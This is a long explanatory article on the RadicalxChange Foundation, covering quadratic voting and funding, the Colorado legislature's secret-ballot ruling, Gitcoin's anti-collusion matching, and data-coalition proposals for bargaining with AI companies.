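# The RadicalxChange Foundation: quadratic voting, data dignity and AI governance

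## How the foundation began, what it proposed and who runs it

The RadicalxChange Foundation, or RxC, is a small American nonprofit that designs new rules for voting, funding public goods, owning property and bargaining over data. The economist Glen Weyl founded it in 2018, soon after he and the law professor Eric Posner published *Radical Markets*. RxC now describes its field as "Participatory governance for the age of AI", and its website lists work on the UN Global Dialogue on AI and with 500 Indonesian newsrooms that bargain collectively with AI companies. It comes up in debates on AI because AI companies train their systems on millions of people's writing, and because somebody has to decide whose wishes those systems follow. Both problems involve weighing many people's competing claims, and RxC has proposed ways to do that since before the current wave of AI.

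*Radical Markets* applies prices and auctions to areas that usually do without them. It has chapters on migration, antitrust and payment for data, but its proposals for a voting rule and a property tax shaped the foundation most.

### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and casting v votes on an issue costs v squared credits. Two votes cost 4 credits and ten cost 100. The first vote costs 1 credit and each additional vote costs 2 credits more than the one before, so the second adds 3 to the total, the third adds 5 and the tenth adds 19.

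The total cost is the square of the number of votes so that the cost of each extra vote rises in a straight line. Suppose a voter thinks each extra vote has a small chance p of tipping the result, and winning is worth u to her. Once she has v votes, one more is worth pu and costs about 2v, so she buys votes until the two are equal, at v = pu/2. If everyone has the same p, a person who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, and the vote total measures how much everyone cares combined. For example, if 60 people favour a motion with a stake of 1 each and 40 oppose it with a stake of 2 each, the motion passes under majority voting but fails under quadratic voting, with 80 votes against for every 60 in favour.

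Weyl worked on the proofs with Steven Lalley, a statistician at the University of Chicago. Lalley and Weyl (2018) showed in *Quadratic Voting* that no other price rule gets this right in every case. If the price is the cube of the number of votes, people's votes rise only with the square root of their stakes, so the 40 opponents cast about 57 votes against 60 and the motion passes. A flatter price errs the other way. At a power of 1.5, votes rise with the square of the stake, and one person with a stake of 10 outvotes twenty people with a stake of 1, though their stakes add up to twice hers. Majority rule lies at one extreme of this family of rules and dictatorship by the voter with the largest stake at the other. Economists had proposed quadratic prices in the 1970s for public goods that come in continuous amounts. Weyl's contribution was to apply them to yes-or-no votes.

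The argument so far assumes that everyone has the same p, and strictly speaking they don't. The harder proof is in Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*. It assumes:

- a choice between two options, with votes paid for in money;
- voters who know their own stake but not other people's, and who act to maximise their own expected payoff;
- stakes drawn independently from one known distribution with upper and lower limits;
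- a very large number of voters, N, and an outcome that shifts smoothly when the total is close to zero.

Under these conditions, the expected loss compared with the best possible decision goes to zero as N grows. In fact, p is only approximately equal across voters, and only outside the extreme tail. When the population leans one way, a voter at the far end of the losing side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The theorem still holds because the chance that the electorate contains such a voter shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

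The theorem also requires that each person have only one account. This condition fails on blockchains, where anybody can open as many accounts as they like. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows that splitting a balance equally over n accounts multiplies its votes by the square root of n, so a hundred credits that would buy 10 votes from one account buy 20 from four.

A bigger problem arises when voters spend free credits instead of money. Selling votes for cash would favour the rich, so practical versions, including the one Colorado legislators used, give everyone the same number of credits. When votes cost money, a voter weighs them against other things she could buy, so the number she buys shows how much she cares. But credits can only be spent on votes, so if there is a single question and everyone has 100 credits, the mildly interested and the desperate will all cast ten votes, and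 the result will be the same as under majority rule. With many questions on the ballot, voters show which ones matter most to them, but not how much they care compared with other voters. Someone whose livelihood depends on every item has the same 100 credits as someone who finds them all faintly interesting.

Lalley and Weyl knew this, and in their 2018 paper they avoided the problem by assuming a long run of small decisions, with credits that keep their value for later votes. They also assumed that society regards the distribution of credits as fair, and they measured welfare in credits. A one-off poll with credits that expire doesn't fit these assumptions. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, wrote that nobody had yet rigorously studied the free-credit version. They argued that the results for voting with money carry over to very large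 electorates, where each voter spends so little that even a tiny budget is enough. This argument is weak. Spending shrinks in the money model because money has other uses, but their own definition of the free-credit version drops the payment term, so voters have no reason to save.

Free-credit voting may still be useful, but the case for it has to rest on trials because the theorem doesn't cover it. Lalley and Weyl cited laboratory experiments in which people's votes rose roughly in line with their stakes, but they still advised against high-stakes political use until there had been more experiments at a smaller scale.

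### The self-assessed property tax

The property tax is meant to stop owners from blocking worthwhile sales. An owner can hold out for more than a thing is worth to her, guessing at what the buyer could pay, so some sales that would benefit both sides never happen. A single household can block a railway this way. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) proposes requiring owners to state a price for what they own, pay a yearly tax on that price, and sell to anyone who offers it. The economist Arnold Harberger had suggested self-assessment in the 1960s as a way to raise revenue in Latin America. *Radical Markets* calls the scheme a "common ownership self-assessed tax". RxC prefers *partial common ownership*, a phrase already in the subtitle of the 2016 draft.

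CoinDesk's *The Changemaker*, a 2020 profile of Weyl, gives an example. A home has a market value of $300,000. Its owner would rather stay, so she lists it at $360,000, the price at which she wouldn't mind leaving. At the 7% rate Weyl suggested, she pays $25,200 a year. If someone offers $360,000, she has to sell, and she gets $60,000 more than the market price. Listing the house at $1 million would protect her better but cost $70,000 a year. Listing it at $200,000 would cut her bill to $14,000 but encourage someone to buy it for less than it's worth. Each extra $10,000 on the price costs her $700 a year whether or not the house sells, and she gets the extra $10,000 only if it does. Listing above $360,000 therefore makes sense only if she thinks the chance of a sale that year is above roughly 7%.

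The tax can discourage owners from improving their property. If a new kitchen raises her price by $50,000, it adds $3,500 to her yearly bill, so she may not build it. In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner and Weyl (2017) put the best compromise for most assets at a tax of 5 to 10 percent a year.

Most people who hear the idea worry about losing their homes. A Cato Institute review of the book called the forced sale "horrific". The property scholar Katrina Wyman made a more careful objection in *In Defense of the Fee Simple* (2017), which defends the "fee simple", the ordinary perpetual ownership of land in American law. She wrote that the critics of ownership had offered little evidence that land is badly misallocated, that perpetual ownership is to blame, or that the reform's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. She would still object even with that evidence, because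 the right to refuse a sale protects people from the whims of others.

Posner and Weyl reply that people can keep whatever they like by pricing it high, but a higher price means a higher tax. The owner above would pay $49,000 a year more to list at $1 million than at $300,000, while under ordinary ownership she can refuse buyers without paying anything. The tax revenue would go to public goods and social welfare, so a poorer household might gain money overall and still lose its house.

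Weyl later tried a more philosophical answer, in a reply to the legal scholar Hanoch Dagan, who had faulted the book for neglecting autonomy. *A Crossroads, Not an Island* (Hitzig and Weyl, 2020) argued that individuality comes mainly from a person's social ties. It's hard to see how this helps the homeowner, whose neighbourhood is one of those ties. By the end of that year Weyl had conceded a good deal. *Why I Am not a Market Radical* (Weyl, 2020) said that community structure was "almost completely absent from the proposal", and that who may take what, and at what price, would have to depend on it. The objection still stands for homes, but it has less force for internet domain names and broadcast spectrum, where the 2016 draft expected the tax to be straightforward to apply.

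RxC applied the idea to art with Serpentine Arts Technologies, part of the Serpentine gallery in London. Berman, Ivanova and Prewitt (2023) set out the initial argument in *Rethinking Art Ownership*. The partners held a day-long gathering in London that November (Somerset House, *Beyond Cultures of Ownership*). They also gave out £3,000 grants after a call that drew 71 submissions (Serpentine Arts Technologies and RadicalxChange, *The winning projects from our Open Call for New Models for Interdependence*).

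The art version, described in RadicalxChange's *Partial Common Ownership of Art*, is milder than the tax. The artist and a "creator circle" of people and communities behind the work write a licence that sets how long a holder, or "steward", keeps the work and what percentage of the price goes to the circle. At the end of each cycle, the steward can renew and pay that percentage again. Otherwise a new steward takes over, and the outgoing one gets part of the new payment. Nobody can force a sale during a cycle. This removes most of the insecurity, but also the constant threat of purchase that was meant to make owners list accurate prices. Geo Web, an outside project that licenses digital land, stays closer to the original. Its *Partial Common Ownership* rules let any participant force a transfer by paying the listed price.

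The main pilot is Fairclouds, which RxC developed with the Aerocene Foundation. Visitors to a website explore a landscape of clouds and can become stewards of the artworks hidden in it. The purpose is to support Indigenous communities around Salinas Grandes, in northern Argentina, who oppose lithium extraction on their ancestral lands. A first beta cycle went live in spring 2025, according to RadicalxChange's newsletter *Federated Data Bargaining with OpenMined*. RadicalxChange's *Partial Common Ownership for Serpentine Arts Technologies* lists the results as a working prototype, the pilot itself and a network of interested artists and institutions, but does not give the number of stewards or any sum paid to the communities. The trials therefore show that people can write such a licence and build the software for it, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the property rule moves things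 to better uses.

RxC's list of prototypes also includes community currencies, which circulate within a particular group. RxC reports no results from them on that page.

### From a book tour to a foundation

The book's keenest readers were blockchain developers. Weyl told CoinDesk he had been "really negative on cryptocurrency" when people in that field began sharing his 2017 property paper. He sent an advance copy of the book to Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain platform Ethereum, and remembers getting 25 pages of comments back. Buterin reviewed the book warmly in public but warned that some of its schemes would require too much thought from the people living under them. The two then wrote a manifesto and, with the economist Zoë Hitzig, the paper that introduced quadratic funding, which applies mathematics similar to that of quadratic voting to donations. Buterin also joined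 the foundation's board.

Weyl told CoinDesk for *Ethereum's New Radical* that by October 2018 he had given 73 talks in six months and was getting about five requests a day. He and others set up the nonprofit to cope with the interest. Its first conference, in Detroit in March 2019, brought together 400 people and 89 speakers, including Buterin and the film-maker Boots Riley. RadicalxChange (2019) reported in its press release that more than 100 volunteer meetup groups had formed within a year. It thanked the Kauffman, Hewlett and Sloan foundations, Omidyar Network, Microsoft and several blockchain companies for their support, without giving amounts. In 2020 Weyl put the blockchain share of the community at 25 to 30 percent.

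That release still described the mission as "dramatically expanded competitive, free and open market mechanisms" in the service of equality. But by December, in *Radical Exchange 2.0*, Weyl (2019) was calling the book's picture of the isolated individual a central mistake. His 2020 essay explained how this affected the mathematics. Quadratic voting adds up the square roots of what each person spends, and the theorem behind it assumes that people act independently. Weyl thought that married couples, co-workers and members of the same church should count as "somewhere in between" one person and separate people. He admitted that without such an adjustment, tight cliques would probably dominate.

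His replacement was pluralism, which Weyl (2022), in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, defined as a philosophy that fosters diverse social groups and cooperation between them. In voting, it means that support from people who are unlike each other should count for more than the same amount of support from people who are alike. One of his arguments is that members of the same circle tend to share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence. He cited a proposal by Buterin to shrink the quadratic bonus for people who already act together. Weyl recognized that people could cheat by hiding their friendships, but argued that social ties are too valuable for people to undermine. That may be true in a village, but people lose very little by hiding a tie on an anonymous website.

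The essay came out in February 2022, months before ChatGPT. It set pluralism against AI, which Weyl saw as a centralising project to replace human abilities. RxC's present slogan comes more from that argument than from the book.

Matt Prewitt, a lawyer by background who had also worked in crypto, ran the foundation through most of this change. He became co-director with the artist Jennifer Lyn Morone in 2019, was president by 2020 and still held that post in the spring of 2025. He also hosted the foundation's podcast, RadicalxChange(s), and discussed art and democracy with Victoria Ivanova of Serpentine in one episode. In October 2025 RadicalxChange (2025) announced Jess Scully as executive director. Scully, a former Deputy Lord Mayor of Sydney, wrote *Glimpses of Utopia* and has a background in city government and the arts.

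According to the announcement, the artist Christopher Kulendran Thomas chaired the board, and the political theorist Danielle Allen had recently left it. The other members named were Buterin, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the policy scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter. The website lists a team of three: Scully, Jack Henderson as director of operations and Paula Berman as director of programs and partnerships. Volunteers run the local chapters, and there is a monthly community call.

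Weyl also holds posts at two other groups whose work is easy to mistake for RxC's. His Microsoft Research staff profile, *E. Glen Weyl*, lists him as founder and research lead of the company's Plural Technology Collaboratory, and as co-founder and chair of the Plurality Institute. On his website, Weyl describes the Collaboratory as a Microsoft special project with university and industry partners, and the Institute as something like a professional association for researchers in the field. RxC is a separate charity with its own board and staff. A Collaboratory paper or an Institute meeting may draw on the same ideas, and often the same people, without being the foundation's work.

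## Quadratic voting in Colorado and quadratic funding at Gitcoin

Colorado's House Democrats ran one of the first political trials of quadratic voting with free credits in the spring of 2019.

### The Colorado polls

Each year Colorado's budget committee sets aside a small sum for new bills. In 2019 it set aside $40 million, and the bills competing for that money would have cost more than $120 million. The year before, Chris Hansen, a Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, gave each House Democrat 15 votes to cast for 15 bills. He told The Colorado Sun that this produced a "big blob" of bills with roughly equal support. A friend from graduate school then put him in touch with Weyl.

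In the new poll, 41 members each had 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. RxC helped run it, and the Democracy Earth Foundation supplied the software. A member could buy ten votes on one bill, or one vote on each of 100 bills. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, nobody put everything on one bill, and many members spread their votes thinly. The most popular bills still finished well ahead of the rest. An equal-pay bill came first by a wide margin, and health care bills took five of the top ten places.

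Party leaders treated the ranking as advice. They reconciled it with a separate list from the Senate and funded more than 40 bills, partly by trimming the cost of the lower priorities. They also funded some bills that had ranked low, including an overhaul of sales tax collection. Two of the session's biggest proposals, on sports betting and on ending taxpayer refunds, also got few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues were right to save their tokens, because those bills were going to get money anyway.

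The theory predicts this, since a voter buys votes in proportion to her stake multiplied by her chance of changing the result. So the ranking doesn't measure how much members cared. A low total could mean that few people wanted a bill or that everyone thought it was safe.

It's also unclear whether the tokens did better than a simpler method would have, because nobody tried both on the same members and the same bills. Comparing 2019 with 2018 doesn't settle it, since the bills were different and Democrats now controlled both chambers. Senate Democrats, worried about software glitches, ranked their favourite bills in 2019 instead. Rachel Zenzinger, who led appropriations there, called ranking "definitely not as cool, but more straightforward" and thought it reached a similar outcome.

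The method spread anyway to working groups of state officials, who began using it with spreadsheets in June 2020, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. They practised by voting on their favourite sports teams, then debated proposed goals for the year and voted on those. A behavioural health task force of ten public and private agencies voted on 19 proposals and found strong support for one, a new state agency, which the governor endorsed. The governor's office did not adopt the results of some other polls, which disappointed participants.

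Colorado's Senate Democrats joined the House Democrats in using quadratic voting in 2021, and Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* lists "clear prioritization signals" as the main result of five years of pilots. A clear list saves leaders time, but it isn't evidence that they chose better bills.

### The secret ballot ruling

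State senator Kerry Donovan's 2022 bill to spend $3 million a year on investigating wildfires passed the Senate unanimously, then died in the House without another hearing. She blamed its low score in the poll. *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022), by the public radio station KUNC, reported that party leaders had refused to release the results. Hansen insisted that the poll was "not voting", though he had told RxC in 2020 that it was "a secret ballot, essentially".

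The following year members had 99 credits for 140 bills, and leaders released the totals for the first time. KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) noted that the documents still didn't show how any individual had voted. That July the Public Trust Institute, a conservative nonprofit, and a resident named David Fornof sued.

Judge David Goldberg ruled on 5 January 2024. The Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024) describes how the poll worked, based on facts both sides accepted. RxC emailed legislators links to its online portal, which listed pending bills in four categories. When voting closed, RxC added up the votes, emailed the totals to the legislature and destroyed the individual score sheets.

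The legislature's lawyers argued that there had been no meeting, because members had voted alone, and no formal action, because no bill had passed or failed in the poll. Goldberg rejected both arguments. He held that members hold a "serial meeting" when they each send their views to a go-between that reports back to all of them. No Colorado appeals court had ruled on that idea, so he relied on decisions from other states, mainly Nevada and Hawaii. He also held that ranking the bills meant adopting a position. Colorado's open-meetings law forbids public bodies to adopt a position by secret ballot, which it defines as any vote that withholds the voter's identity or choice from the public.

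Goldberg went further and wrote that legislators had set out to get around the law, which he inferred from how the portal worked. Since 2019, Hansen had given a different reason, to free members from political pressure, but his refusal to publish even the totals made that harder to believe.

The judge called quadratic voting "a useful tool" that legislators could lawfully use in the open, and barred them only from using it "without full transparency". He dismissed the request for the old score sheets because state law requires a separate lawsuit for public records. The plaintiffs also hadn't shown that the sheets still existed.

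Legislators dropped the tokens, though they could have kept them and published the ballots. In April 2024, House and Senate Democrats used a Google form to pick a limited number of bills in each of three categories, and the party published their names and choices. The form was optional, and some members skipped it. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats are eliminating secrecy from a survey they use* (2024) reported that about 320 bills were competing for $25 million. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) found a five-way tie for first place among the Senate's more expensive bills and a two-way tie in the House. Equally weighted picks had also produced ties in 2018.

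The Colorado General Assembly also changed the law with *Senate Bill 24-157* (2024), which took effect that March. The act exempts written messages between legislators from the open-meetings law and requires public notice of a meeting only if a quorum takes part at the same time. This weakens the "serial meeting" half of the ruling, but the act doesn't mention the ban on secret ballots, so an anonymous poll would still be legally risky. Jeffrey Roberts, who directs the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, reported in *2024 open meetings law exemptions a barrier to transparency* (2026) that the exemptions were still in force on 1 December 2026, when his group and the League of Women Voters testified against them.

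### Would open ballots change the votes?

Hansen argued for secrecy because members would show what they really wanted if their colleagues couldn't see their votes. Donovan doubted that the poll reflected only members' own preferences, because lobbyists knew when it opened and emailed members the night before. But since the votes were secret, the lobbyists couldn't check whether their emails had worked.

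Secrecy also made it harder to trade votes. Voters can gain a lot by trading under a quadratic rule. Suppose two members have 100 tokens each, and each cares about only one bill, but not the same one. Voting separately, each can buy ten votes for her own bill. If they make a deal, each can spend 98 tokens to buy seven votes for each bill, so both bills get 14. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows more generally that two voters who collude in this way each multiply their power by the square root of two. A secret ballot makes the deal hard to enforce because either member can put all her tokens on her own bill without showing her partner how she voted.

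Open ballots would probably change how members vote, by making their promises to lobbyists, party leaders and each other easier to enforce. Constituents could check promises too, which was Goldberg's point. The Colorado evidence doesn't show how large the effect is, because the 2024 form changed the voting rule and the secrecy at the same time, and without the old score sheets there is nothing to compare it with.

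### The quadratic funding formula

RadicalxChange's *Direct Democracy in the Quadratic Rockies* mentions that the foundation built its Colorado voting app from open-source code by Gitcoin, a separate organisation that raises money for open-source software and other shared projects, mostly around Ethereum. The Ethereum community was a convenient place to test RadicalxChange's ideas because its backers had money to give away and its developers could change the rules between funding rounds without legislative approval.

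Gitcoin used the funding rule that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, first circulated under the title "Liberal Radicalism". To find what a project should receive, take the square root of each gift, add the roots together and square the result:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their contributions add up to 100, and the project receives the square of that sum, $10,000. The donors supply $100 and a sponsor matches it with $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, with no match.

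The rule is meant to solve the free-rider problem. A donor to a shared project bears the whole cost of her gift but gets only a small part of the benefit, so people give too little. Suppose one of the 100 donors adds a cent. Under the formula, the project's total rises by about a dollar, so her cent is worth giving if an extra dollar for the project is worth at least a cent to her. If all 100 donors stop at that point, the last dollar is worth a cent to each of them and a dollar to the group, which is what it cost. Buterin and colleagues showed that this holds in general under standard economic assumptions, provided that donors act independently and somebody pays the full match.

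No sponsor can promise that, so Gitcoin divides a fixed pool. Suppose two projects have each raised $100, one from 100 people giving $1 and the other from 25 people giving $4. Under the full formula, the matches would be $9,900 for the first and $2,400 for the second, a total of $12,300. If the pool holds only $1,230, each project gets a tenth of its match, or $990 and $240. Projects with many supporters still do best, but an extra cent from one of the 100 donors now raises her project's total by only about 3 cents, instead of about a dollar under the full formula. One of the 3 cents is her own gift, and the other two come out of the second project's match. The proof that donors will give the right amount no longer applies.

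*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) found from Gitcoin's records that the matching money ran out early in each round. It ran out faster because donors tended to spread small gifts over many projects. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) examines a stricter version of quadratic funding, in which the organisers keep the donors' gifts and pay out only the matching pool. A project can then receive less than its supporters gave.

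### Fake donors and real friends

The match grows with the number of donors, so one person can increase it by posing as many. If one person splits $100 across 100 accounts, the formula sets the project's total funding at $10,000, of which $9,900 is the match. If a third project did this in the example above, the fixed pool would cover only about 5.5% of each project's claim. The third project would collect about $550, and the honest projects' matches would fall from $990 and $240 to about $550 and $130.

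Quadratic votes at blockchain organisations have the same weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* replayed activity at five of them to estimate what a takeover would cost an attacker who spread tokens over many wallets. The takeover would be between 1,172 and 4,039 times cheaper than under one token, one vote. At Uniswap, a trading platform, about $75,000 would be enough, while the same sum in a single wallet would buy less than half a percent of the votes needed. The replay assumes that honest voters don't react.

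Gitcoin's first defence is to check donors. It asks them to link social media accounts to its Passport and put up some tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). For the software rounds of October 2025, donors needed a Passport score above 50 or more than 15 "stamps", each a piece of evidence that an account belongs to a real person. Only gifts above $1 counted towards the match, according to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*.

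These checks don't stop real people from cooperating. Two project founders with $100 each, for example, draw no match if each gives it all to her own project. If they instead trade support, as in the Colorado vote trade, and each gives $50 to both projects, the full formula awards each project $200, so the pair receive $400 for the same $200.

Pasquini found a "significant amount of reciprocal backing" at Gitcoin and thought it could be a sign of such strategies. It could also be ordinary goodwill. The organisers of a climate round wrote approvingly in Gitcoin's *GG21 CCN Climate Solutions Retrospective* of "clear patterns of mutual support" among returning projects. Donation records show that two people fund each other, but not why, so nobody has a reliable figure for how much money went to collusion.

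The later fixes therefore reduce the match for anyone who appears connected, rather than trying to detect bad intentions. In the original formula, the match is a sum over pairs of donors, and a pair who give a and b add 2√(ab). Buterin proposed in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* to shrink that amount for pairs who often back the same projects, and a Gitcoin employee confirmed in a reply that Gitcoin did this in its seventh round.

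Its successor, connection-oriented cluster match, works on groups:

1. Gitcoin sorts donors into groups using their donation records, so people who back the same projects tend to land together.
2. Within each group, it adds up the gifts before taking the square root. A group therefore counts roughly as one large donor and draws no match from its own members.
3. It pays a match for each pair of different groups that support the project.
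4. If a donor in one group also has ties to the other, it shrinks her gift before matching that pair.
5. It scales the results to fit the pool.

Without the fourth step, the same 100 gifts of $1 earn no match if all the donors belong to one group, so the project receives $100. If the donors come from four unconnected groups of 25, each group's root is 5, the roots add up to 20, and the project receives $400. With ten unconnected groups of ten, it receives $1,000. The person with 100 accounts gains nothing if the accounts all give to the same projects. She can make them look unrelated by giving to other projects from some of them, but that costs her money.

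Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) argued that the method sends the most money to projects with "genuine, diverse community support". But genuine support isn't always diverse. A tool that one small group of specialists depends on may have no other donors, and the method treats those specialists much like a ring of fake accounts. *Connection-Oriented Cluster Matching*, a set of notes on the method, quotes Gitcoin's acknowledgement that it works best for large, diverse communities and that new or niche projects need a better balance. The climate organisers tested the method on two earlier rounds and found that it "flattened results", so they combined it with the original formula.

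Weyl co-wrote the cluster match paper, which appeared at a computing conference. In *New ACM article*, one of his co-authors told Ethereum researchers that the method wasn't perfect and asked for criticism.

### What Gitcoin pays out now

A former Gitcoin executive, commenting on the *Gitcoin DAO 2026 Budget Request*, credited quadratic funding with "$70m in outcomes", a looser measure than money paid to projects. Figures for single rounds are more definite. Gitcoin (2026) reported that its 23rd round, in April 2025, paid out about $1.3 million in matching funds, while donors gave $95,278. Because the matching pool is so much larger than the donations, a small donation can redirect a large sum, which gives people an incentive to create fake donors.

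That round was also the first in which Gitcoin supplemented quadratic funding with retroactive funding, which pays for completed work. For the 24th round, which opened in October 2025, Gitcoin split the programme into six areas on the theory that no single method suits every kind of project. Two of them, developer tools and software that connects different blockchains, still used quadratic funding with cluster match. Luz, in *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, counted 1,286 donors, whose gifts directed $300,000 in matching money to 64 projects, or about $233 per donor.

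Gitcoin lists several other methods for the same round, including conviction voting, in which support gains weight the longer a person holds it, and MACI, a system that hides how people voted. MACI's designers wanted to prevent a voter from proving her choice to someone who had paid for it, the same protection that Colorado's legislators lost. Parts of the round ran well into 2026, including one that lasted until March, described in *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round*. Gitcoin still uses quadratic funding in 2026 as one of several methods.

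### Proving that a donor is one person

To apply a quadratic rule, an organizer has to know which accounts belong to separate people, and cluster match also requires knowing who is connected to whom. In *Decentralized Society* (2022), Weyl, Puja Ohlhaver and Buterin proposed getting both kinds of information from "soulbound" tokens, which a holder can't sell or transfer. Universities, employers and clubs would issue them as records of degrees, jobs and memberships. A new fake account would have few of these tokens. A funding rule could also treat two donors with many tokens in common as connected, and reduce their match.

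The obvious objection to these tokens is privacy, since a public blockchain would show everyone a person's employer, clubs and perhaps her church. "Decentralized Society: Finding Web3's Soul" acknowledges this and suggests letting holders decide what to reveal. That doesn't help much when someone with power over the holder, such as a landlord or a government, can insist on seeing everything and treat a refusal as suspicious. The paper also warns that the tokens could help lenders and officials discriminate automatically against disfavoured groups.

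Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). They were worried about AI systems that pass for people online. In their scheme, a trusted body such as a government gives each person at most one credential. The holder can prove to a website that she has one without revealing who she is. Each site sees a different pseudonym, and sites can't link the pseudonyms even if they work together.

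A credential like this would block the donor with 100 accounts, unless she could rent other people's credentials or the site accepted credentials from many issuers. It would do much less about collusion, because the two founders who agree to back each other's projects would each hold a valid credential. Gitcoin could still group donors by what they fund on Gitcoin, but it couldn't see that two of them share an office.

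## Data dignity and collective bargaining with AI companies

In its work on data, RxC wants people to act together because it thinks they have little power over technology companies individually. Gitcoin, by contrast, reduces matching funds for donors who seem to be acting together.

*Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (Henderson and Prewitt, 2023) traces the idea to *Who Owns the Future?*, a 2013 book by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In 2018 Lanier, Weyl and three co-authors proposed treating data as labour. They argued that the posts, searches and photos people give to internet companies are work that goes into the companies' products, and that the companies should pay for it. Lanier and Weyl made the broader case for data dignity in the *Harvard Business Review* the same year. They wanted people to share control over the data they help create and the money it brings in, with intermediaries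 negotiating for large groups.

The payments might be small. If AI companies paid $1 billion a year to a coalition of 100 million people, each member would get $10, before the coalition's costs. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article on a similar scheme, lists pricing among the problems still to solve. Supporters can reply that members would also gain a say in how companies use their data, which is worth having even if the payment is trivial. This is a good reply, but it doesn't support the larger promise in RadicalxChange's *The Data Freedom Act* that data income would help build "a more robust and inclusive middle class".

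### Why people can't sell their data one at a time

Erichsen and Prewitt (2020) argued in *Solving the Social Dilemma* that letting each person sell her own data, a seemingly simpler alternative to organising a coalition, can't work because data is hardly ever about one person. An email sits in both the sender's and the recipient's inbox, so if either can sell it, the other has no control over it. A person's genome also contains information about her parents and cousins.

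This overlap also lowers the price. Suppose an insurer would pay $100 for the genome of any one of four siblings, because it reveals most of an inherited risk in the family. The other three genomes would then add only $10 each. A sibling who waits for $100 may find that her brother has sold first, leaving hers worth $10. She is therefore better off accepting $90, he is better off accepting $80, and so on down to about $10. If the four bargained together, they could ask for as much as $130 or refuse to sell. A sibling bargaining alone has little reason to hold out, even if she would rather keep the risk private, because a sale by any of the others reveals most of it. When millions of people have nearly interchangeable data, one more person's data is worth almost nothing to the buyer, and the price falls towards zero.

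Henderson and Prewitt add that the highest bidder is often the wrong buyer. Someone who plans to fence off an oasis and charge for the water may pay the most to learn its location, though a lost hiker needs that information more. Members of a data coalition could vote not to sell to such a buyer. This is why RxC wants coalitions to be democratic bodies and not just sales agents.

### The Data Freedom Act

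RxC sketched a law for such coalitions in 2019 and released it in 2020 as the Data Freedom Act. Prewitt, who led the foundation, wrote the first draft with Weyl and others. The act would have made each coalition a fiduciary, with a legal duty to put its members' interests first. It also set out ways to settle disputes between coalitions, audit them and share profits among them. Companies would have had to work with coalitions to get the best recent data for advertising or AI training.

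Prewitt, in *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, imagined looking back from 2022 on a world where a law like this had passed. He gave three reasons why coalitions couldn't emerge without lawmakers:

- Companies would go around the coalitions and buy from whoever sold most cheaply, so the law has to oblige companies to negotiate with them.
- Coalitions need special rules to keep them independent of the data companies and to sort out overlapping claims.
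- People need to be able to hand their existing privacy rights, such as those under Europe's GDPR, to a coalition that acts for them.

In this imagined world, people can't use the workplace chat service Slack if their coalition fails to agree on terms with it. The coalition's power comes from that threat, but giving up Slack is a lot to ask of someone whose employer relies on it.

The Act has remained a proposal. Henderson and Prewitt wrote in 2023 that coalitions had "struggled to gain momentum" without legal support. The EU's Data Governance Act recognises data intermediaries, but Henderson and Prewitt objected that it treats them as marketplaces rather than fiduciaries. RadicalxChange claims that its draft "greatly influenced" later efforts, including the EU's Data Union Strategy and a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, but offers no evidence beyond the resemblance.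 The Senate bill would let people sue AI companies for using their creative work, which is different from bargaining as a group.

Because they couldn't count on lawmakers, Henderson and Prewitt looked at what coalitions could do with software. They pointed to OpenMined, a nonprofit whose tools let outsiders ask specific questions of a dataset without receiving a copy of it.

### What generative AI changes for publishers

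Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argued in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that AI weakens news publishers, even though publishers usually own the copyright in their articles and so start from a better position than internet users. Their position paper, from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, relies on economic reasoning rather than new data.

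Information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of one more copy, which is almost nothing. Publishers have earned a living because copyright limits copying and because readers needed time and skill to find and digest information. AI does both cheaply. It can also pass on the facts in an article, which copyright doesn't protect. A newspaper's investigation can therefore become more useful to the public while earning the newspaper less. If publishers respond by investigating less, AI companies will eventually have less reporting to draw on too.

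Publishers who negotiate alone are also easy to replace. In MyData's *Saving Journalism with Sectoral Data Bargaining* (2025), three RxC staff members wrote that an AI company can get similar material elsewhere, or take it and accept the legal risk, so a publisher that walks away may get nothing.

Vincent and colleagues want publishers, researchers and artists to form joint ventures that pool their material, negotiate licences and block AI companies from getting the same material by other routes. Competition authorities would confirm in a "safe harbor" rule that these ventures don't break antitrust law. Machine-learning researchers would find better ways to measure how much a piece of data improves a model, so that sellers know what to charge, and designers would build tools that show people how companies use their data. Vincent and colleagues also ask AI safety advocates for funding and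 AI companies for support, on the grounds that everyone loses if good information becomes scarce. I don't expect much support from the companies, because each benefits from a healthy press whether or not it pays, and so would prefer its rivals to pay.

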